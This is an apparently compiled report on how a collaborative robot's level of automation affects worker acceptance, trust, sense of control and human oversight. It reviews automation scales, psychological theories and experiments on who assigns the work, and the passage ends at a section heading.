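# How a collaborative robot's level of automation affects worker acceptance and human oversight

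## What a collaborative robot is and how its level of automation is described

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot that works in a space it shares with people, without a permanent fence around it. Most cobots are jointed arms on a bench or a trolley. The same arm inside a locked cage would be an ordinary industrial robot, because the term describes how a robot is used more than what kind of machine it is. Factories use cobots where full automation fails because the parts vary, sensors cannot detect them, or each customer wants something slightly different. Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022), in *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, reviewed 61 experimental papers on these shared spaces. They describe work divided by strengths, with the robot handling heavy loads and repetition and the person dealing with unplanned situations.

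A cobot's level of automation is how much of a task it decides and does without a person, where "decides" means only that software, rather than a person, selects the next action. For example, the same worker and cobot could assemble a small gearbox at three different levels. At the first, the worker commands each move by pressing a button, such as one to fetch the housing and another to turn it over, and the arm waits between presses. At the second, the cobot's software works out the next step and shows it on a screen ("fetch the second shaft"), but the arm stays still until the worker taps to approve. At the third, a camera tracks the assembly's progress, and the arm fetches, holds and hands over parts without waiting for approval, while the worker fits them.

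### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of automation levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of undersea vehicles whose arms and sensors a person controls from a distance. It ranks the ways in which the operator and a computer could divide the work. Later researchers mostly use the restated version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The table paraphrases that version. It replaces "computer" with "robot", as does *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a 2023 review of farm robots.

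| Level | How the robot and the person divide the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The robot gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | The robot offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The robot narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The robot suggests one option, which the person may ignore |
| 5 | The robot carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The robot gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
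| 7 | The robot acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The robot acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
| 9 | The robot acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The robot decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

The gearbox station's second setting is level 5. Replacing the approval tap with a cancel button that works for three seconds would make it level 6. The robot's proposal would be the same, but failing to cancel it would count as consent, even if the worker was looking away.

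The third setting could be anything from level 7 to level 10, which differ mainly in how much the robot tells the person. At level 7 the robot already chooses and carries out the action, so the higher levels reduce the information the person receives but add little to the robot's work. A researcher who compares level 5 with level 9 therefore changes both the robot's share of the task and the worker's knowledge of it, and either could explain a difference in how people react.

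The first setting does not fit the scale well. The worker makes every decision, which suggests level 1, but the arm does all the lifting, which level 1 rules out. Parasuraman and his co-authors addressed this by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. The ten-point scale applies most naturally to the last two.

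With the stages separated, the first setting is low in choosing and high in carrying out. Adding a camera that finds every loose part on the bench would make it high in gathering information too, while the worker would still pick each step. In the reverse arrangement, software inspects the half-built gearbox, works out which screw should go in next and lights it up with a projector. The worker, who has no say in the order, drives the screw by hand. That station is high in choosing and low in carrying out. Both designs might be labelled "medium automation", but the worker's job would be very different in each. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to decide how much to automate at each stage because, in their view, automation changes what people do rather than simply taking work off them.

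### Adapting the scales to robots

Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for operators controlling a manipulator remotely, so it doesn't cover how workers feel when they stand within a cobot's reach. Beer, Fisk and Rogers worked on adapting the scale to robots in a 2012 technical report, *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, and published the framework as a journal article in 2014. They argued that robots differ from other automation because they can move about, handle objects and interact socially. They defined a robot's autonomy as the extent to which it can run its own operations without outside control.

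Their framework divides a task into sensing, planning and acting, and at each level assigns every part to the human, the robot or both. This again gives a ten-point scale. The scale starts with fully manual work and two forms of remote control. These are followed by batch processing, in which the person plans and the robot executes, and decision support, in which both contribute to the plan and the person chooses. The next two levels are forms of shared control. Under "human initiative", the robot does the whole task while a person watches and steps in if it struggles. Under "robot initiative", the robot prompts the person for help. The last three levels are executive control (the person gives only a broad goal), supervisory control (the person monitors and can override) and full autonomy.

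Initiative is the useful addition for cobots, because the worker or the robot has to start each exchange at a shared bench, and the older scale covers who approves an action but little about who starts the exchange. Beer and colleagues also tied the scale to psychology, proposing that a level of autonomy be judged by its fit with the task and by variables such as acceptance, trust and awareness of the situation. They treated what a robot should do as a separate question from what it can do. However, they were writing about service robots in homes and professional settings, each paired with one person, and mentioned industrial robots mainly as examples of machines that had so far been little more than automation. Applying their framework to a factory arm is therefore an extension, though a reasonable one.

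Researchers still use their definition. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, a 2026 interview study, adopts it and describes two ways that autonomy affects work. A robot's autonomy helps determine whether it is equipment that a worker operates or something closer to a coworker. It also determines how long the worker can leave the robot unattended.

Many papers that mention robot autonomy never define it. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers that mention autonomy in their titles, abstracts or keywords. They found a stated or implied definition in 235, while another 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". The definitions fell into six groups. The largest, with 178 papers, was operational autonomy, the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator,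 which is equivalent to its level of automation. Another 34 papers used autonomy in a cognitive sense, meaning that the robot seems to have a mind of its own, for instance by making moral judgements or pursuing its own goals.

Kim and her co-authors point to one study that links more robot autonomy to more trust and another that links it to less. They argue that both can be right, because the first appears to concern human intervention and the second the robot's mental faculties. So when two studies of "autonomy" disagree, it makes sense to first check what each one varied.

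Kim and colleagues also object to describing automation on a single scale, which implies that whatever the robot gains the person loses. They treat the robot's autonomy and the person's involvement as separate quantities, and give the example of a drone swarm, which does a great deal on its own and still keeps its human operator busy. A cobot arm, too, might plan its own movements while the worker sets the order of assembly and corrects it throughout. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, takes a similar view and calls for reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI recommends, how far the work proceeds without input, and who holds the authority to approve and override.

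Worker autonomy is a worker's freedom to decide what to do, when and how. It is distinct from the robot's level of automation, and can increase or decrease as that level rises. For example, a cobot that fetches parts on its own may leave the worker free to plan the day, or it may set the pace of the work.

### What researchers measure

Acceptance is a person's willingness to work with the robot. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people, usually in a questionnaire, whether they would like or intend to use such a machine. A stronger test is a forced choice, in which people try two modes of the same robot and say which they would keep. This ranks the modes clearly, but someone who dislikes both still has to pick one. Actual use can be misleading evidence in a factory, because the manager often decides who works with the cobot, and a worker may use it every day mainly because the job requires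 it.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the robot, whereas engineers calculate the risk of injury from speeds, forces and data on what hurts or injures a human body. An arm that is too light to hurt anyone can still make people jump. *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a robot architecture that handles injury and startle in separate layers. One layer keeps physical contact below injury limits. Another uses experiments that counted people's involuntary movements at different robot speeds and distances, and restricts the robot's motion so that the chance of a flinch stays within a range the designer picks.

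Questionnaires are the most common measure here as well. The alternatives in the review by Hopko and colleagues include heart signals, the electrical response of the skin, and the distance a person keeps from the robot. Bodily signals can be recorded continuously, so a researcher can see which movement caused a reaction. But they are ambiguous. The heart speeds up when a person lifts or hurries as well as when they are afraid, and one study in the review found no difference in heart signals between its stressful and unstressful conditions. Distance is less informative at a workstation, because the task largely determines where people stand.

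Trust is a person's readiness to rely on the robot when they could lose something if it fails. EU-OSHA's *Advanced Robotics and Automation*, a policy brief from the European Union's agency for safety at work, stresses that more trust is not always better. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the robot can do. In Hopko, Wang and Mehta's review, 13 of the 20 papers that measured trust used agree-or-disagree questionnaires. The review also notes that most questions about perceived safety were part of trust questionnaires, so a trust score may partly reflect whether people expected the arm to hit them.

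Sense of control is a person's feeling that they determine what happens in the task. Researchers generally measure it by asking people to rate it. The feeling may not match how much control the person actually has. For example, a worker with a stop button has real control over the arm but may still feel forced to keep up with it.

Transparency is the extent to which a robot's design lets a person know what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. Because it is part of the design, experimenters tend to set it themselves, for example by turning a display of the robot's next move on or off, and then ask whether people understood. This check matters because too much information can hide the one item a worker needs, as EU-OSHA warns.

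Oversight means that a person monitors the robot and can notice an error and stop or correct it in time. The most direct way to measure it is to plant errors, such as having the cobot pick up the wrong gear, and record how many of them people catch and how quickly. Measuring situation awareness and mental workload helps to explain the result. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next, and researchers can test it with questions during the task. Mental workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the task takes up. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as effort and time pressure.

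The number of times people intervene is hard to interpret as a measure of oversight on its own. Hopko and her co-authors list it under both trust and perceived safety. A worker who stops the arm may have spotted a fault, may doubt the machine in general, or may want it further away.

The choice of participants also matters. Excluding four unusually large samples, the experiments in that review averaged about 21 participants, and the average age was 27, compared with about 45 for workers in American machinery manufacturing. Only 13 of the 61 papers reported whether participants had any experience with cobots.

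A worker can easily score high on one of these measures and low on another. Someone with a bad back may choose the gearbox station's third setting every time because the arm lifts the housings, yet still flinch whenever it swings past. This worker accepts the robot without feeling safe near it. A colleague who has built a thousand gearboxes beside the same slow, predictable arm without a fault may feel entirely safe, stop watching it, and miss a bearing it seats upside down. The colleague judged only the risk to their own body, but oversight required attention to the bearing. EU-OSHA warns more generally that people who trust a robot too much may stop monitoring it while it still needs watching, and that unnoticed defects can go on to damage the work or injure someone. A comfort score would not detect this lapse in monitoring, and might even be highest when it occurs.

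This report asks two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether giving a cobot more to decide and do makes people feel safer and more willing to work with it, or less. The second is at what point more automation leaves people less able to notice and correct the cobot's errors.

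## Why more automation could raise or lower acceptance

Long before cobots reached factories, psychologists had theories about why people adopt new machines and how they react to losing control at work. Some imply that workers will want a cobot more as it takes over more of a task, and others imply the opposite. Most of these theories were not developed with robots in mind, so applying them to cobots requires extra assumptions, and the predictions depend considerably on which assumptions are made.

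### Why acceptance might rise

The argument that more automation could raise acceptance rests on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis proposed in 1989 to explain why people use information systems. In this model, people judge how useful a system would be in their work and how easy it would be to use. These judgements shape whether they intend to use it, and the intention leads to use. At the gearbox station, a cobot that fetches and holds parts without waiting for commands spares the worker both the lifting and the button-pressing. The worker should therefore find it more useful and easier to use than an arm that needs a command for every move, and should be more inclined to use it.

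Automating more of a task may not make a cobot more useful to the worker if, for example, it fetches the wrong shaft one time in ten. Later versions of the model also add other factors. *Human-Robot Collaboration in a Smart Industry Context*, a study of people's responses to described situations, includes trust and social support alongside expected performance and effort. Adding trust makes predictions of acceptance less certain, because the worker has to rely more on a more automated robot. The model also doesn't include what the worker gives up as a separate factor, so losing control of the work sequence affects the prediction only if it makes people rate the robot as less useful or harder to use.

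### Why acceptance might fall

Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, proposed that mental strain depends on how a job's demands combine with its decision latitude. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), decision latitude combines control over the task with the use of skill. Karasek tested his idea on national survey data from Sweden and the United States. Heavy demands do the most harm to people with little say in how to meet them.

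A more automated cobot may choose the sequence and set the pace, which gives the worker less control over the work. If the worker still has to keep up with the arm and catch its mistakes, demands stay high, strain rises, and the worker becomes less willing to use the cobot. Pollak, Paliga, Pulopulos and colleagues (2020) drew on this argument in *Stress in manual and autonomous modes of collaboration with a cobot* to predict that people would feel less stress when they triggered each step themselves than when the cobot ran the sequence on its own.

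But a cobot can also reduce demands. If the arm does the heavy lifting and waits until the worker is ready, the worker loses some latitude but has less to cope with, so strain need not rise. Karasek's model also predicts that work with few demands and little latitude makes people passive. Such a worker might be content but poorly prepared to step in.

The model predicts strain rather than acceptance, so the step from strain to unwillingness is an addition to it. The model also concerns chronic stressors, and researchers have mainly used it in epidemiology, so half an hour with a cobot in a laboratory is a weak test of it. Results from ordinary jobs are also mixed. *Karasek's (1979) job demands-control model* (2010), a summary of the research, describes most of it as inconsistent.

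According to reactance theory, which Jack Brehm set out in 1966, people who lose a freedom they believed they had want it more and try to get it back. A worker who has always decided the order of assembly would resent a cobot that starts deciding it, and might override the arm or ask for the old setting. A new recruit who never chose the order should object less, having lost no freedom. In Karasek's model, however, low decision latitude can strain both workers.

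Reactance also implies that people will resist help more if they didn't ask for it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports experiments on this with AI help, not robots. People found unrequested help more threatening to their self-image than requested help, and those who felt more threatened were less willing to adopt it. But the difference was larger for human helpers (average threat ratings of 2.83 for unrequested help and 1.83 for requested help) than for AI. People also found requested help more threatening from an AI than from a person. Making a cobot wait for a request may therefore reduce resistance less than having a human colleague wait would.

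Self-determination theory, which Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, along with competence and connection to others. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as the experience of acting willingly and in ways one endorses. This differs somewhat from worker autonomy, because someone can satisfy the need while following clear instructions from an employer whose goals they share.

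According to this theory, more automation lowers acceptance when workers feel pushed along by the robot, because frustrating their need for autonomy produces pressure and conflict. But a cobot that takes over dull work and leaves workers time for work they value could raise acceptance. Glawe and colleagues found no evidence that people can have too much of this kind of autonomy, so the theory gives no reason to expect workers to tire of having a say.

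*Stay back, clever thing!* (Stein, Liebold and Ohler, 2019) distinguishes two threats from autonomous technology, one to people's immediate physical safety and a more abstract one to the idea that humans are unique. In this model, both contribute to a general experience of threat, which then lowers acceptance. A worker beside a cobot that acts without asking may be less sure where the arm will go next or whether they could stop it. They may also see it make choices that used to take a skilled person.

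In the study behind the model, 125 people met a virtual-reality agent that they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Their sense of control over the situation and their views on human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and people who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. This support for the model is only correlational, and because everyone met an agent presented as fully autonomous, the study could not show that more automation causes more threat. Unlike a cobot, the virtual agent also could not hit anyone.

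The model leaves out unemployment, probably the first threat a factory worker would mention. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) uses a broader scheme that includes "realistic" threats, such as those to jobs, and "symbolic" threats, such as those to uniqueness and values. The kind of automation may also matter. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), respondents distinguished between recognition, prediction, recommendation and decision-making. These functions resemble the stages of automation, so people might react differently to a camera that finds parts than to software that chooses what to do with them.

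A sense of control could also weaken the effect of automation on acceptance. In *Agency in Socio-Technical Systems*, Zafari (2020) used a model in which perceived control changes the relationship between the agency people attribute to a robot and their attitudes towards it. If that is right, workers might accept a highly automated cobot as long as they feel able to overrule it.

### Why both could happen at once

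*My Colleague is a Robot* (Paluch, Tuzovic and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same feature of a robot can both attract people and put them off. It uses appraisal theory, Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's account of stress, partly because other researchers had argued that acceptance models don't fully apply to workplaces. Employees first weigh the robot's possible benefits and drawbacks for them (the primary appraisal), then consider what they can do about it (the secondary appraisal). These appraisals make them more or less willing to collaborate with the robot.

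The 36 people interviewed, including hotel managers, a bus driver and a dentist, mostly worked in service jobs. They thought a robot would be helpful only if it could do tasks by itself, and they liked the idea of handing over heavy or tedious work such as carrying luggage. But they also saw its autonomy as a major obstacle. They worried about losing their jobs, about surveillance, and about machines that decide without considering the consequences. Almost all of them wanted to be able to control the robot.

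Paluch and colleagues call this a trade-off between the person's control and the robot's autonomy. Benefits and risks would grow together if both come from the robot acting alone, though Paluch and colleagues do not say this outright. In that case, more automation would give people more reasons both to want the robot and to refuse it.

People would weigh these reasons differently. The paper sorts employees into embracers, who cooperate fully; supporters, who hand over tedious tasks but keep the decisions; resisters, who refuse to work with the robot; and saboteurs, who try to stop its introduction. These types are at best a starting point, because the interviews concerned humanlike robots that serve customers, and nearly a third of the participants had little experience with service robots.

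### What the theories predict for a middle level

The theories differ most clearly over a middle level of automation, such as the gearbox station's second setting, where the cobot proposes each step and the worker approves it.

| Theory | Prediction for the middle level | Result that would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Technology acceptance | Between the extremes, unless approving steps is more effort than commanding them | People find the more automated cobot more useful and easier to use, but want it less |
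| Demand-control | Best if the cobot removes demands and leaves the worker the decision; worst if it sets the pace and leaves little say | Under heavy demands, losing latitude adds no strain |
| Reactance | Little resistance while the worker approves each step, then a jump when the cobot acts unasked | People who used to choose the steps give up the choice as easily as those who never had it |
| Self-determination | Good if the approval is a real choice, poor if it is a formality | People feel pushed along by the cobot, with no loss of motivation or well-being |
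| Threat | Between the extremes | People feel more threatened by a more automated cobot but are no less willing to use it |
| Appraisal | Best, worst or in between, depending on how fast benefits and risks grow | Either the benefits or the risks that people see stay flat as automation rises |

Reactance theory makes the most specific prediction. Workers' resistance should jump between level 5, where they tap to approve the robot's action, and level 6, where they have a button to cancel it, even though the arm does the same work at both levels. If resistance instead rises steadily with the amount of work the robot does, reactance is probably not the main cause.

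The appraisal account has the opposite problem, because it can fit almost any result. Suppose people rate the benefits of the three gearbox settings at 2, 5 and 6, and the risks at 1, 2 and 5. Subtracting risks from benefits gives 1, 3 and 1, so the middle setting scores highest. If people instead rate the middle setting at 3 for benefits and 4 for risks, the results are 1, -1 and 1, and it scores lowest. In both cases, benefits and risks rise from each setting to the next. Researchers can test the account only if they measure benefits and risks separately, because a single acceptance score would not show either one.

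Experiments that compare only a manual and an automatic mode can't separate these theories well. If people prefer the automatic mode, they may find it more useful, or it may have reduced their demands more than their latitude. Adding a middle mode and measuring usefulness, strain and threat separately would narrow down the explanation.

### Evidence on how free and in control people feel

In several of the theories, working with a robot changes how free or in control people feel, and researchers can test this step separately. Glawe and colleagues searched five databases for studies of it, found 728 records and kept 22 studies, ten of them from 2023.

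The studies fall into two groups that hardly overlap. In the first, researchers mostly treat autonomy as a psychological need and measure it with questionnaires about choice, independence and being oneself. In the second, they study the sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. This is close to what this report calls sense of control. Five of these studies use intentional binding, an effect in which the gap between a voluntary action and its result seems shorter than it is. A participant might press a key, hear a tone and estimate the delay. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The method doesn't rely on people describing their feelings, but pressing a key to produce a tone is very different from working a shift at a workstation. No study combined the two approaches, so it remains unclear whether people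 must feel in control of their actions to satisfy the need for autonomy.

Glawe and colleagues sorted the possible influences into five groups: exposure to robots, the robot's communication, its adaptiveness, its likeness to a human, and differences between individuals. None of the groups had a consistently positive or negative effect. For exposure, two experiments found that people felt less agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. But hospitality and tourism employees in China reported more autonomy if their roles involved service robots. A study of industrial robots found less autonomy in repetitive work and more in social or computer-based work.

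In one of the communication studies, an experiment with delivery robots, people nearby felt more agency when the robot displayed its own predicted path. They felt less when it displayed the path it predicted they would take, apparently because they felt pressure to follow it. A cobot that lights up the worker's next screw might similarly reduce the worker's sense of agency, even if its designers added the light to help.

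The closest evidence on a middle level of automation comes from a survey of people who had worked with cobots. Respondents associated help given only when needed with more autonomy for the worker than constant help or no help, although younger respondents reported more autonomy with no help. Research on other technology also suggests that, past a certain point, more assistance reduces people's sense of agency. In the studies of humanlike robots, however, the robot's apparent autonomy did not affect people's sense of agency.

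The review can't show what a higher level of automation does, because it covers only robots that can run without an operator and excludes studies that used "autonomy" to mean the robot's autonomy. Only two of the 22 studies concern industry. Glawe and colleagues could not pool the results because the studies were too different, and they did not formally assess the studies' quality. They later learned of two relevant studies that their search had missed. One found that workers' psychological needs were more often satisfied in Finnish workplaces without robots. The other compared types of collaboration with a robot and found no significant difference in perceived autonomy, although the average was highest at the highest level of collaboration.

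Most of the research used short tasks, and only two interview studies touched on longer-term effects. One asked dementia-care staff about their experience with pet robots, and the other asked people to imagine living with a companion robot. The lack of long-term evidence makes it harder to choose between the theories. Reactance could fade as workers get used to a cobot that chooses the next step, whereas the strain in Karasek's model should build up over months of high demands and little latitude.

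## Experiments on who assigns the work

To find out whether people mind a robot making decisions for them, several experiments change only who divides the work between the person and the robot, or who picks the next part. They automate more of one stage, choosing an action, but keep the physical work much the same, which makes people's reactions to the robot's decisions easier to test.

### A mock factory with three ways of dividing the work

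Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, set up a mock factory where a participant, a wheeled PR2 robot and an experimenter playing a human assistant worked as a team to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit had to be checked for missing parts at an inspection station, carried back and built. The participant and the assistant could both fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch. The robot took two minutes per kit, longer than the average person, and the experimenters told participants this was because it was doing an extra check.

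Several rules made the 16 jobs (eight fetching, eight building) hard to divide well. Only one team member could use a station at a time, the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it, and one particular kit had to be complete before anyone fetched another.

The experiment varied how much control the participant had over this division. In the manual condition, the participant assigned every job. In the semi-autonomous condition, the participant chose only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the autonomous condition, the robot assigned every job. In all three, the robot's scheduling software set the order and start time of each job, so participants never controlled timing, which the next section covers.

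Twenty-four people, recruited around a university campus and aged 27 on average, each worked under all three conditions in a 90-minute session. The order of the conditions varied from person to person because people build Lego faster with practice.

| Who assigned the jobs | Average time to schedule | Average time to assemble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant assigned all jobs | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
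| Participant chose only their own | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Robot assigned all jobs | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The team finished almost six minutes sooner when the robot assigned all the work than when the participant did. Most of that saving, 285 of the 347 seconds, came from scheduling rather than assembly.

In an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs and least willing when they had to assign everything themselves, with partial control in between. The researchers had predicted that people would like partial control best, because they could pick the jobs they preferred without having to plan for everyone. Participants also rated the robot-scheduled team higher than the partly self-scheduled one on seven questions, including how well the team collaborated and how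 satisfied they were with its performance. The paper reports significance tests for these ratings but not the average scores, so it is unclear how strong the preference was.

Participants' ratings of the robot's trustworthiness and of their comfort with it did not differ significantly depending on who assigned the work. Neither did their ratings of how necessary they were to the team's success, although Gombolay and colleagues had worried that automatic scheduling would make workers feel devalued. With only 24 participants, however, the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

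### Whether people liked the robot's authority or the time it saved

The obvious explanation is that participants liked being on a faster team and not having to do the scheduling, and cared little about who had authority. Scheduling by hand was laborious. Participants had to compare how long each of three workers, human or machine, would take on 16 jobs, then write their assignments on a blank sheet of paper. They did this only once, so they had no chance to get quicker at it. One participant wrote that "planning for three agents was a headache for me".

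The difference between the manual and semi-autonomous conditions supports this explanation and suggests that relief from scheduling mattered more than faster assembly. Participants clearly preferred choosing only their own jobs to assigning all the jobs, although this reduced assembly time by only 18 seconds, compared with 207 seconds for scheduling.

But the experiment can't confirm the explanation, because the robot was always fastest when it had the most authority. The experimenters also did not tell participants their times, although people would presumably notice the difference between five minutes of paperwork and a 30-second wait. Time spent standing around did not predict which condition people preferred (correlation 0.125, not statistically significant). A better test would give participants scheduling software as fast as the robot's, or make the robot take five minutes too.

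Gombolay and colleagues partially tested this in a second experiment, which repeated the task with 24 people and a human co-leader in place of the robot. Like the robot, the co-leader only fetched kits and did so at the same pace. The co-leader pretended to write the schedule with pen and paper, but the experimenters produced it with the same software as before. Scheduling took 220 seconds when participants assigned everything, 106 when they chose only their own jobs, and 30 when the co-leader assigned everything.

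The division of authority between participants and a human co-leader made no significant difference to whether participants would work with that person again. This suggests that saving time and effort doesn't fully explain why they wanted the robot to take over. The only ratings that differed were satisfaction with the team's performance and whether the team had worked as fast as possible. Both were lowest when participants shared the scheduling with the co-leader, even though the team worked faster then than when participants did all the scheduling themselves.

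People seem to have responded to something about the robot as well as to the time saved. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people expect less of a robot than of a person, and that good scheduling therefore improves their opinion of a robot more. This is plausible, since scheduling was the only thing this robot did well. People also gave the human co-leader higher ratings for trust, respect and understanding, which may have left those ratings less room to improve.

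The very small p-values reported for this explanation probably overstate the evidence. To show that authority changed opinions of the robot more, the analysis compared each participant in one experiment with each participant in the other. This produced 576 pairs from only 48 people, with each person appearing in many pairs.

### Taking on too much work

Participants who could choose their own jobs gave themselves more work than the robot would have given them, by an average of 12% when they chose only their own jobs and 11% when they assigned everyone's. With the human co-leader, they took on about 7% more work when they assigned everyone's jobs but about 11% less when they chose only their own. Participants varied widely in both experiments, and many did not follow these average tendencies.

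Gombolay and colleagues attribute the extra work to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take them and overestimate how long it will take others. They suggest that the fallacy may be stronger when the other team member is a robot. However, participants had a list of how long each team member needed for each job. The robot's slowness can't explain the difference either, because the human co-leader was just as slow. Participants may simply have been reluctant to rely on a robot, but the experimenters didn't ask the people who worked with the robot how they divided the work. They added those questions only in the second experiment.

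The paper also concludes that participants kept the robot busy fetching kits for themselves rather than for the assistant. The evidence is hard to interpret because the paper describes the counts ambiguously, and the same pattern did not appear with the human co-leader.

If factory workers also take on too much, letting them decide how work is divided could increase their workload. In Karasek's model, they would gain decision latitude but face heavier demands, so their strain could rise or fall.

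### Letting the robot choose the next part

Gutman, Olatunji and Edan (2021), in *Evaluating Levels of Automation in Human–Robot Collaboration at Different Workload Levels*, gave the robot a much smaller decision. A small desktop arm with a suction gripper brought cubes one at a time, and participants arranged them to match a pattern on a screen. At the low level of automation, the participant worked out which cube to use next and selected it on the screen. At the high level, the participant only asked for a cube, and the robot brought the right one in an order the experimenters had programmed.

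The high level may also have given people less control over timing. Every run at that level took exactly 87.3 seconds because, according to the article, the time depended only on the robot's movements. A fixed time is hard to reconcile with participants asking for each cube when they were ready.

The participants were 80 industrial engineering students, aged 26 on average, who received course credit. Each tried both levels of automation, but under only one of four workload conditions, with 20 people in each:

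- The basic group matched the colours of the cubes.
- The complexity group also had to match numbers written on the cubes.
- The puzzle group matched only colours, but had to play *Rush Hour*, a puzzle about freeing a toy car from a traffic jam, at the same time.
- The combined group had both the numbers and the puzzle.

People finished faster at the high level, averaging 87.3 seconds compared with 107.9 at the low level. The robot made about the same number of errors at both levels, such as dropping a cube or bringing the wrong one. The study's overall score for quality of task execution therefore favoured the high level, but mainly because the robot did not have to wait for someone to choose a cube. Usability was also significantly better at the high level, but the difference between the averages, 4.36 and 4.31 on a five-point scale, was too small to matter much in practice.

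Preferences varied much more. According to the abstract, most participants preferred the high level when workload increased but the low level when the task was complex. In the results table, however, most people in the combined group, whose task was also complex, preferred the high level.

*Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care* (Gutman, 2021), a master's thesis on the same experiment, provides counts that explain the difference. It gives the figures for the puzzle and combined groups directly. The other two figures come from subtracting those from the thesis's totals, and could be off by one because the totals don't quite add up.

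| Group | People who preferred the high level |
|---|---|
| Basic | About 12 of 20 |
| Complexity | About 4 of 20 |
| Puzzle | 18 of 20 |
| Combined | 13 of 20 |

The puzzle made people more likely to want the robot to choose, while the numbers made them less likely to. Most people who had both still wanted the robot to choose. The abstract's statement about complexity is therefore true of the complexity group, and of the complexity and combined groups together (23 of 40 preferred the low level), but not of the combined group alone. The article's statistical tests fit these counts, with a significant difference between the basic and complexity groups and almost none between the basic and combined groups.

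The thesis is also inconsistent about its overall result. One sentence reports that 59% of participants preferred the low level, but the counts show that 47 of the 80 (59%) preferred the high level.

The puzzle's effect is easy to explain, because choosing cubes would keep interrupting the puzzle. The effect of the numbers is harder to explain. Gutman, Olatunji and Edan suggest that people want more control when a task is complex and something is more likely to go wrong. But the complexity group reported less workload than the basic group (11.2 compared with 12.6 on the combined workload score) and gave the robot the highest reliability rating of the four groups. Perhaps the numbers just made choosing cubes more interesting when people had nothing else to do, but the experiment did not test this.

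The cube experiment found no sign of reactance, in which people resent losing a choice. Of the 40 people who started at the low level and then lost the choice of cubes, 24 preferred the high level, compared with 23 of the 40 who started at the high level.

Gutman did find something like reactance in a separate experiment, in which 21 people aged 70 to 86 cleared a table with a robot at three levels of automation. Most of those who went from a low level to a high one felt they had lost control, and some complained that the robot had stopped listening to them. The order of the levels also affected which one people preferred, although half still preferred the highest. Reactance may not have appeared in the cube task because people chose cubes for less than two minutes, too briefly to care about keeping that choice.

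### When people divide the work themselves

Tausch's German dissertation, *Task Allocation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), reports one online and one laboratory experiment in which having a say in how the work was divided made people more satisfied. In the online experiment, 151 people were asked to imagine making lollipops with a robot in eight steps. One group divided the steps between themselves and the robot. A second group read that the robot had divided them, and a third read that management had. In both of these groups, the participant and the robot each had four steps.

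People who divided the steps themselves felt more autonomy at work and were more satisfied with how the decision was made, the division itself and the day's output. Everyone had read that the output was 10,000 lollipops, with no other figure for comparison, so higher productivity does not explain why this group was more satisfied. The Lego experiment did not compare arrangements at equal output, because giving people authority also made the team slower.

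However, people who divided the steps themselves could give themselves less work. They took about 3.5 of the eight steps on average, and six of the 50 kept only the one step the robot couldn't do. Having less work probably doesn't explain the result, because the steps people chose had no measurable effect on their satisfaction. The larger problem is that nobody actually made any lollipops, so dividing the steps badly had no consequences.

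Satisfaction was about the same whether the robot or management had divided the work. This may be the more realistic comparison for many factory workers, who don't choose their tasks. *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* (Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues, 2023) describes the division of work in current assembly systems as static, whereas human factors research has explored more flexible arrangements. A worker whose tasks have always come from a planning department may lose little when a robot takes over the planning. But about 40% of the people in the robot group thought the company had made the decision, so the experiment only partly separated the two conditions.

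Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, ran a laboratory experiment in which 87 people made goods with a real robot. Either a support system divided the work, the system proposed a division that the participant could revise, or the participant divided the work alone. People reported more autonomy and more control over the process when they divided the work themselves, but also more mental effort. Satisfaction with the process appeared to be lower when they had no influence, and they preferred either deciding for themselves or being able to revise the system's proposal. When the system was involved, people who trusted it more were more satisfied.

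*Adaptive task sharing between humans and cobots in assembly processes*, a thesis on a method for dividing tasks flexibly, similarly reports that workers were more satisfied with how tasks were divided when they used the method than when they did not.

### Why the experiments disagree

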